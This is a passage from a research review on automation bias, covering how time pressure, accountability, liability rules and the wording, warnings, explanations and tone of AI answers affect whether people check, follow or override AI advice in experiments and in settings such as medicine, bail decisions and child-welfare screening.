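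Time pressure also increased the experts' reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it. Part of this increase may be noise. The scale counts any change from the expert's first estimate, even one away from the AI's, and hurried estimates probably vary more. The experts' estimates were still closer to the truth with the AI than without it, whether or not they had a time limit.

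In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found that people followed an AI's suggestions more often when they had longer to make their final decision. This seems to contradict the results above, but the participants had already given an answer of their own, and the extra time gave them a chance to change it.

People in a hurry may tend to stay with whichever answer they have first, which would reconcile the experiments. Swaroop and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure or answer one sees and adjust too little. Time pressure would then make people more likely to follow the AI if its answer comes first, but more likely to keep their own if they have already answered. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, so the AI's figure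 was probably the first one they considered that day. Shaw and Nave's participants saw the puzzle first and had to spend some of their 30 seconds asking the chatbot, which may be why the limit did not make them follow it more.

The hotel review results fit this explanation less well, because people answered first and still gave up more correct answers under the time limit. But their first answers were little better than guesses, so they may not have been very attached to them.

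### Doubting, checking or overriding

Time pressure could keep people from doubting an answer, checking it or overriding it. A little evidence suggests that it weakens doubt. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another study of pathologists, found that they normally follow an AI's estimate more closely when it is near their own earlier one, but that this pattern weakened under time pressure. A large disagreement is a reason for doubt, and hurried pathologists seemed to take less notice of it. They may not have had time to form a new estimate to compare with the AI's.

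Most of the evidence on checking comes from work outside simple experiments. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (*Offloading Score*, 2026) gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. Developers with one hour used the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6 per cent of their interactions with it and rejected it in 15.6 per cent. Those with four hours used it with little or no change in 11.9 per cent and rejected it in 22.8 per cent. This suggests people examine AI output less closely when they are short of time. But the researchers did not record whether the rejected output was faulty, so the developers with four hours may have caught more mistakes or just had more time to do things their own way.

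Workers themselves mention a lack of time. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their jobs. The barriers to critical thinking included time pressure, lack of awareness, limited motivation and difficulty improving the AI's responses in unfamiliar fields. Only some of these barriers stop people from acting on a doubt. Workers who said they had no time may well have doubted the AI's answer, but those who weren't aware that it needed scrutiny had no doubt to act on.

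These are self-reports, and lack of time is a more flattering explanation than not caring. People also can't report being too busy to check a mistake they never noticed. Lee and colleagues found that workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Extra time might therefore not help much when workers already believe the answer.

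To study overriding, Shaw and Nave combined the data from all three experiments and looked at the puzzles on which people had opened the chatbot and read a wrong answer. They separated people who rejected that answer and solved the puzzle from people who rejected it but gave another wrong answer.

| Response to a wrong answer | All conditions combined | With the 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 73.2% | 80.0% |
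| Rejected it and answered correctly | 19.7% | 6.2% |
| Rejected it and answered wrongly | 7.1% | 13.8% |

Hurried people followed 80.0 per cent of the wrong answers. They still rejected a fifth, compared with just over a quarter overall, but how often they then found the right answer changed more. The time limit roughly tripled the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it, though the estimate is very uncertain (the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88). Shaw and Nave report a lower figure of 72.3 per cent, rather than 80.0, for the second experiment alone, so they presumably counted some cases differently, perhaps those in which time ran out.

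Time pressure therefore seems to interfere most with checking a doubted answer and finding a better one, though hurried people can still reject the AI's answer. This conclusion is tentative because none of these experiments asked people under a deadline, before they decided, how likely they thought the AI was to be wrong.

If a user has no time to find a better answer, following the AI may be her best option even when it is unreliable. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, without a time limit, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved about 50 per cent of the puzzles, and those who used it once or never solved 51.5 per cent. With 30 seconds per puzzle, the regular users solved about 42 per cent and the others 34 per cent. The figures for regular users assume that the chatbot was right exactly half the time. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed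 in other ways. Still, the chatbot seems to have helped people somewhat when they were short of time, but not otherwise, even though it was wrong on half of the puzzles.

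## Accountability, blame and workplace rules

In most of the experiments described so far, a wrong decision cost participants a few cents or nothing. At work, an employee may have to justify her decision to a manager, an inspector or a court. Having to answer for whether the decision was right gives her a reason to check the AI and override it when she finds an error, but having to justify departing from the AI's advice gives her a reason to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong. Many jobs involve both. For example, a nurse who dismisses an automated alert may have to fill in a form explaining why, while a colleague who acts on a false alert does not.

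### Answering for accuracy

In *Automation*, Skitka describes a flight simulation in which 40 students worked with an automated aid that told them when to press certain buttons. The students knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. Six of the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges or the map, and the students obeyed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student obeyed none. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94. But they were also steering with a joystick, so many may have obeyed without looking at the gauges.

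Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability reduced errors of omission and commission. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability in work with automation, and this was one of them.

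The other evidence is mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more inclined to feel accountable. Pilots may also feel responsible for their aircraft whatever an experimenter tells them, which would leave them less room for improvement than the students had.

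There is little comparable evidence about modern AI. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) is a registered experiment on whether accountability for an AI forecasting tool's errors changes how much people rely on it. It is due to run until December 2027.

Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, who found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know the views of the person they will answer to. Employees usually do know their manager's views. If a manager chose the AI system and often praises it, her staff can guess that following its answer will be easier to defend than rejecting it.

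### How mock jurors judge a rejected recommendation

Doctors may have to defend their decisions in court. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked a representative sample of US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as high. Depending on the version, the doctor accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability. The analysis covers 1,356 people.

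*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. The study included German physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case.

| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
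|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults in 2020 rated a doctor who accepted the advice at 5.77 and one who rejected it at 3.87. This gap exaggerates the penalty for disagreeing with an AI, because the doctor who rejected the advice also gave a very unusual dose. When two doctors gave the same dose, the one the AI agreed with was rated 1.22 points higher in 2020, for either dose, but only 0.42 points higher in 2023. Americans may have become less impressed by AI in those three years, though Tacconelli and colleagues also worded the question a little differently.

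German adults rated doctors who gave the unusual dose almost the same whether or not the AI supported it. German physicians' ratings differed by about three quarters of a point. If court-appointed experts think like these physicians, a German doctor who departs from both standard practice and an AI's advice would be in a weak position.

A doctor who ignores unusual advice and gives the standard treatment may not be as safe as she might expect. In 2020 people rated this decision slightly below accepting the advice, and in the later samples there was no significant difference between the two.

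These ratings are based on a short story, while real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides. The patient also came to harm in every version, so whenever the doctor rejected the AI's advice, the advice seemed right. A doctor who overrides bad advice and prevents an injury is unlikely to be sued. The experiments therefore measure how people judge an override that fails, but not how often overrides fail. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is very confident that the advice is wrong may still reduce her overall risk by rejecting it.

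Radiologists face a similar problem if they miss something that an AI has found. Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warned that missing an abnormality that AI correctly finds could be legally worse than missing it without AI. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by the radiology AI company AZmed, reports that 72.9 per cent of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* explains that participants were less severe if they also learned the AI's error rates. Someone who knows that an AI raises many false alarms can more easily see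 why a careful radiologist might disregard one.

The order in which the radiologist works also seems to matter. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which mock jurors again considered a radiologist who, in both versions of the case, missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the only reading came after the AI's alert, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had first read the scan independently and then looked again with the AI's result. The researchers did not ask jurors for their reasons, but an independent first reading may have looked like evidence of care.

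Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differs from an AI's recommendation, but they did not assume that following the AI would protect them. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

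### Following an answer to avoid blame

People may follow an AI's advice despite serious doubts if they expect more blame for wrongly overriding it than for following it when it is wrong. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two treatments and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI has recommended the wrong one. The table shows how much blame she expects in each case, in points made up for this example.

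| Her decision | AI is wrong (60% chance) | AI is right (40% chance) | Average blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Overrides the AI | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

Overriding the AI gives the patient a 60 per cent chance of the right treatment, compared with 40 per cent for following it. But overriding also brings the doctor more than three times as much blame on average. If she cared only about avoiding blame, she would follow the AI unless she was at least 83 per cent sure that it was wrong (10 ÷ 12).

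She might follow the AI even if she cares a good deal about the patient. If giving the wrong treatment troubles her as much as 10 points of blame, her average penalty is 7.2 points for following the AI (0.6 × 12) and 8 for overriding it (0.4 × 20), so she still complies.

Accountability for accuracy can instead lead people to override an AI they doubt. Suppose the hospital reviews every wrong treatment, and she loses another 10 points in each review whether or not she followed the AI. Her expected loss is then 13.2 points if she follows (0.6 × 22) and 12 if she overrides (0.4 × 30), so she overrides. The hospital could get the same result without adding reviews by halving the blame for a failed override, which would reduce her expected loss from overriding from 8 points to 6.

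This self-interested compliance is not acquiescence in Risen's sense. It also differs from following an adviser to avoid offending him, because the doctor would comply just as readily in private if a record of her decision might later come out.

### Judges who can point to a recommendation

Bail judges in the United States decide whether someone who has been arrested can go home before trial, and on what conditions. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the newspapers may report it, but nobody finds out if she detains someone who would have behaved well.

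In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied what happened when judges in Kentucky could point to a recommendation. The judges already had an algorithm's prediction of whether each defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money for release if the predicted risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation contained no new information about the defendant.

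Lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 50 per cent. The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, so part of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, Albright attributed a rise of 30 to 40 per cent in lenient decisions near the line between moderate and high risk to the recommendation itself. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no previous convictions or missed court dates, although the prediction could hardly have given judges any new information in those cases.

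Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. This fits the data, but court records don't show judges' motives. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, or found it a convenient default. Albright states the conclusion more broadly in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

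Even if Albright is right about liability, the judges did not necessarily act against their own judgement. Albright's results could include judges who already thought a defendant should go home but feared the headlines, and who could release him more safely because of the recommendation. They could also include judges who thought the same defendant was dangerous but had a new reason to release him anyway.

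Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive partisan election, judges who were running became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so there is little sign that the judges had become better at choosing when to follow the algorithm. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's students were accountable for their accuracy, whereas these judges were accountable to voters, who would mostly notice mistakes in which a released defendant went on to commit misconduct.

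Judges may also use a score to defend a decision they would have made without it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that they cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Such a judge appears in the court record to have followed the algorithm, although the score may not have influenced her.

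Courts and employers can have good reasons to discourage overrides. Other research on bail found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it at their own discretion, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, so a rule that made every override harder would worsen their decisions while improving those of most judges.

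### The Allegheny family screening tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a rule of this kind at its child welfare hotline. Call workers there take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" a case, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If any child on the case scores 18 or more for the risk of being removed from home, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, a call worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

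Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so call workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what call workers had seen and done. The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Call workers clearly took notice of the tool. Their overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45 per cent, but the rate for cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Even so, they often overrode the label, declining to screen in 34 per cent of all the cases that carried it and 43 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. Because the 34 per cent includes the mistaken labels, these figures imply a d′ of at least 0.24 for telling correct labels from mistaken ones. The workers could therefore distinguish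 them to some extent, but they still followed 57 per cent of the mistaken labels.

Call workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they screened in nearly 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. This seems to have been sensible, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and only 15 per cent of the rest. When scores were too high, call workers departed from them noticeably only in the highest range.

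The need for a supervisor's approval can't fully explain this difference, because cases with middling scores didn't require it. Call workers may have been more willing to investigate a family unnecessarily than to miss a child in danger. But people do not always lean towards caution. In Maryland, officials sometimes made arithmetical mistakes when calculating recommended prison sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow those for violent offences that were mistakenly too low.

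De-Arteaga and colleagues think the call workers did fairly well partly because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. When the tool wrongly counted a family's past contacts with child welfare as zero, the correct figure was still in the county's database. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might do worse.

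The records show what call workers decided, but not how many of them thought a label was wrong and screened the case in anyway. They also don't show how much the approval rule discouraged overrides, because the score and the rule were introduced together and no group of workers saw the label but could override it without approval.

Asking for approval might even make some overrides easier, because once a supervisor agrees, the worker is no longer solely to blame if the decision turns out badly. But asking takes time, and a call worker may not want to question the tool in front of her boss. In the doctor's case above, suppose that a colleague's approval cut the blame for a failed override from 10 points to 4 but required 1 point of effort. Her average loss from overriding would then be 6.6 points (0.4 × 14 + 1), less than the 7.2 for following the AI. The effect of such a rule therefore depends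 heavily on whether supervisors are willing to approve overrides and stand by them afterwards.

### A legal power to override

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article also names automation bias as a tendency they should stay aware of. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan.

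These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation has postponed the main deadline for high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for some other high-risk systems to August 2028. The regulation left the human oversight requirements unchanged. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the reform mainly gave the EU more time.

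When the duties do apply, employees may rarely use their power to overrule an AI system. Imagine a loan officer whose system recommends rejecting an application. She suspects that it has misread the applicant's irregular income, and she is entitled to approve the loan. If she does and the borrower defaults, the file will show that she overruled the system. If she follows a mistaken rejection, the applicant goes elsewhere, and the bank never learns that he would have repaid. She can expect blame only for a mistaken approval, even if the system gives her an override button.

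The bank would also struggle to tell from its records whether oversight was working. If loan officers override 1 per cent of recommendations, the system may be very accurate, or they may be afraid to disagree with it. The bank could learn more by having officers record their own view of some applications before seeing the system's recommendation, as in the judge-advisor design, and by approving a random sample of rejected applications to find out whether the officer or the system was right. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that override rights should be "operationally meaningful, not only formally available". For the loan officer, this would mean that her manager judges an override by what she knew when she made it, and asks about wrongly rejected applications as well as bad loans.

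## How the wording and form of an answer affect overriding

The designers of an AI system can word its answers more or less confidently, add a warning or a link, or let the system decline to answer. Researchers have tested most of these features by comparing how often people follow answers with and without them.

The wording and form of an answer can change how well users tell wrong answers from correct ones, how willing they are to override, or both. A warning under every answer doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, but it may make users more willing to override in general or prompt them to check. A feature can help identify errors only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with correct ones.

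### Expressed uncertainty

People respond strongly to how sure an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
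| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 ratings per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may reflect only four people's ratings, but the difference between 4 and 88 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. The figures measure how ready people are to rely on an answer, not whether the phrases help them recognise a wrong one.

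*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment that came closer to testing this. People answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw answers from an AI, which was wrong on half of the questions. One group saw only plain answers. In a second group, some answers began by expressing uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but I would guess that". In a third, some began with impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

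The group that saw first-person uncertainty got 72.8 per cent of the questions right, compared with 63.9 per cent for the group that saw only plain answers. The impersonal wording had no clear effect on accuracy. People without the AI did at least as well as any of these groups, at 74.2 per cent. The next table separates the AI's wrong answers from its correct ones. Its d′ values are rough because they come from averages that the researchers estimated with a statistical model.

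| Group and wording | Wrong answers overridden | Correct answers overridden | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain group | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, plain answers | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, uncertain answers | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, uncertain answers | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.9 |

Within each group, people overrode uncertain answers more often than plain ones but were no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. This is unsurprising, because the uncertain wording was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. But the first-person group did better than the plain group even on answers that expressed no uncertainty. Sometimes seeing "I'm not sure" may have reminded people that the AI could be wrong about anything. They also reported searching the web themselves more often when an answer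 was uncertain (34 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for plain answers).

Expressed uncertainty would be more useful if it tracked the errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and writes "I'm not sure" before 16 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones. A user who overrode exactly those 31 answers would have a d′ of about 1.5 without judging any of the answers herself. But 16 of the 31 would be correct, so she would usually do better to check them than to reject them all. She would then have 31 answers to check instead of 100.

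### When confidence makes people resist

People sometimes move further from an AI's judgement when the AI is more confident. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation and judged whether each was true. A fictitious AI had already rated each account from −50 (very confident it was a lie) to +50 (very confident it was true), and participants answered on the same scale. One group learned that the AI was right 89 per cent of the time, and the other that it was right 54 per cent.

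When the AI judged an account to be a lie, participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end than the AI's. When it judged an account to be true, their ratings were only 5 points closer to the deceptive end. They also moved further from more confident accusations. With the more accurate AI, this made their ratings less accurate than the AI's. The AI's ratings ranked a random pair of one true and one false account correctly about 90 per cent of the time, and participants' ratings did so about 76 per cent of the time. With the less accurate AI, participants did about as badly as the AI.

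However, a participant can end up further from the AI's rating and still follow its accusation. Suppose she thinks an account is probably true, at +10, and always moves halfway towards the AI's rating. If the AI's rating is −5, she ends at +2.5, which is 7.5 points away and still on the truthful side, so she has overridden the AI. If the AI's rating is −45, she ends at −17.5, which is 27.5 points away, but she now agrees that the account is a lie. She therefore complies with the more confident accusation, although by Loconte and colleagues' main measure she has rejected it more strongly.

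Always moving halfway toward the AI's verdict can't easily explain the whole result, because it would also leave people further from the AI when it was more confident that an account was true. In the experiment, the distance between participants' judgments and those verdicts, in either direction, did not vary reliably with the AI's confidence. Participants therefore seem to have been especially resistant to confident accusations.

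Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at detecting lies tended to move further from its ratings, so some probably overestimated themselves. People also generally assume that others are honest, and may want strong evidence before calling someone a liar. Someone who thinks a false accusation is worse than believing a lie has good reason to reject an accusation that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. But this reason should weaken as the AI's confidence rises, if the person thinks that confidence is justified.

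A user can have good reason to trust a less confident answer more. Suppose she believes that a chatbot is equally likely to be careful or careless. On hard questions, a careful chatbot would write "I'm certain" only 5 per cent of the time, and would be right in 95 per cent of those cases. A careless one would write it every time and be right 60 per cent of the time. If the chatbot answers a hard question with "I'm certain", the chance that it is careful falls from 50 to about 5 per cent (0.05 ÷ 1.05), and its answer has only about a 62 per cent chance of being right. Only the careful chatbot would write "I'm fairly sure". If such answers are right 75 per cent of the time, she should trust them more than an answer that says "I'm certain".

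On easy questions, even a careful chatbot would often be certain, so sounding certain would do little damage to its credibility. This may be why confidence persuades people in some experiments and puts them off in others. Few people would expect anyone to be nearly certain from a single paragraph that a stranger is lying. In Loconte and colleagues' study, the less accurate AI was right 54 per cent of the time, which is too rarely to justify near-certainty. Participants' ratings were reliably further from that AI's than from the more accurate AI's only when the verdicts were most confident, which fits this account well.

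The researchers assigned the confidence levels in this experiment at random, so the levels could not have helped participants find the errors. Participants didn't know the levels were random.

### General warnings

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* reports a trial in which 186 fourth-year medical students each diagnosed three fictional patients. The researchers deliberately made every case fit two diagnoses. After each diagnosis, the students read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other one. Some students also saw a prominent version of ChatGPT's long-standing notice that it can make mistakes. The notice did not make students readier to resist the feedback. Because none of the feedback was clearly wrong, the trial could not have shown whether the notice helped students tell good advice from bad.

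A different warning had some effect in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with about 400 people. Participants worked on two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of objects, such as jellybeans, in two photographs. For each task, they gave their own answer, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common. For some participants, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem, because the model might not know their full situation.

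On the logic questions, this reminder significantly raised the ratio of correct to wrong advice that people followed. On the photographs, it made people move their answers less towards the AI's number. But it did not clearly make their final answers more accurate on either task. Across all versions of the advice, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0 to 46.1 per cent after people read the advice. It would have reached 62.1 per cent if they had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the AI had it.

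The reminder may have worked better than ChatGPT's notice because it was part of the answer, or because it gave readers something to do. The tasks and participants also differed, so we can't determine the reason by comparing the two experiments. Each person in the second experiment saw the reminder only four times, and the researchers doubt that its effect would last. People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, so the traveller planning her trip to Copenhagen may have stopped reading the notice under the chatbot's answers months ago.

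### Marked words and missing conclusions

The same experiment tested a more specific kind of warning. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. The researchers highlighted words and fragments in red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37 per cent, and in pink if the probability was between about 37 and 61 per cent. They told participants that red meant uncertain and pink meant slightly uncertain. The highlighting did not reliably improve people's reliance on the model's answers to the logic questions, or their accuracy on either task.

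These marks vary from answer to answer, so they could in principle point to errors. But a word can have a low probability just because several others would fit equally well. In "the museum is usually open", the model might have split the probability between "usually" and "normally" while assigning a high probability to the wrong closing day. The traveller would then see a red mark on a harmless word and none on the mistake. The researchers chose this method partly because others had used it, and acknowledge that other ways of choosing what to mark may be easier to interpret.

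In another version, the AI left the conclusion out of its advice. On the logic questions, it argued for an option without naming it, and on the photographs, it omitted the last step of the calculation. People's estimates moved less towards the AI's number, and some went past it or moved away from it. Leaving out the conclusion made people less compliant, but not clearly more accurate. Some people may have rejected the advice and others may have done the last step differently, but we can't tell which from their final estimates.

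### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives a doubtful user more to examine, but it also makes an answer look better supported. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared the effects of explanations and cited sources. In its main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. An invented AI called Theta gave the correct answer half the time. Some of its answers were a single sentence, while others also had a paragraph of explanation, links to three web pages, or both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

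| Form of the answer | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

People followed one-sentence answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, which makes d′ negative. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible than the right ones.

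Explanations mostly made people more willing to follow the AI. They lowered c by about a quarter of a point whether or not the answer had links, while their effect on d′ was small and inconsistent in direction. They also seem to have reduced people's doubts about both correct and wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, people rated the justification for one-sentence answers at 2.6 when the answer was correct and 2.8 when it was wrong. With an explanation, both ratings rose to 5.5, and the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65 to 28 per cent.

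Unlike the highlighted routes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, a fluent paragraph about plant species or body water rarely exposes its own mistakes.

Links, by contrast, improved discrimination. They raised d′ by about 0.5 without an explanation and 0.3 with one, and barely changed c. But they also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for one-sentence answers), so measuring only confidence would have made the links look harmful.

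Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could.

| When Theta's answer had links | Overrode wrong answers | Overrode correct answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened at least one | 37.0% | 18.3% | 0.6 |
| Opened none | 24.2% | 25.2% | 0.0 |

People who opened links may have been more careful in other ways, so what they read may not explain the difference. They also spent about twice as long on each question. Even so, they followed 63 per cent of the wrong answers. The links were real and mostly accurate, which makes this a favourable test. Broken or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look better supported without helping anyone correct it.

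In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people could search freely, and only 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages they visited were pages the chatbot had linked to. People who want to check an answer may prefer to find their own sources.

Links alone best helped people tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones, but adding an explanation can still lead to more correct decisions because it makes people follow the AI more often. With links alone, people were correct in 73.4 per cent of cases when Theta was right and 31.8 per cent when it was wrong. With both links and an explanation, the figures were 79.9 and 23.1 per cent. At these rates, adding an explanation increases correct decisions overall if the AI is right more than about 57 per cent of the time, and reduces them if it is right less often. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, people would be correct in about 74 per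 cent of cases with both and 69 per cent with links alone, assuming they followed it as readily as they followed Theta.

### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People followed 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones.

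Nineteen participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. But people still followed seven in ten of the self-contradictory answers, and the experiment can't show how many of them had noticed the contradiction. It also can't show whether contradictions help people tell correct answers from wrong ones, because none of the correct answers contained one. A user might reject a correct answer because the chatbot garbled a figure in its explanation. The contradictions also arose by chance on three questions, and the answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

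The researchers had first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. People who spotted an inconsistency often asked more questions. One participant was trying to work out if Tesla had introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded, and ChatGPT dated the car first to 2008 and then to 2006. After three more exchanges, the participant reached the correct answer. But in 13 cases where ChatGPT's first response was wrong, people followed it nine times, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. Most of them apparently had no serious doubt.

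### A warm tone

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. For one group, the chatbot's answers opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to continue. The other group saw the same information in a neutral style. A browser extension recorded which other pages people visited.

When the chatbot was wrong, the warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because the effect on agreement with correct answers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). But the two effects were almost the same size, so warmth probably makes people more willing to follow a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. The warm tone had no clear effect on how often people found the correct answer when the chatbot was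 wrong, perhaps because someone who rejected its answer still had three others to choose from.

Neither the warmth nor the correctness of an answer reliably changed whether people checked it. Checking was largely habitual. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. If a friendly tone works on people who have already looked elsewhere, it may do so by leading them to side with the AI when their sources disagree. Yazan and colleagues favour this explanation, though they did not record what people read on the other pages.

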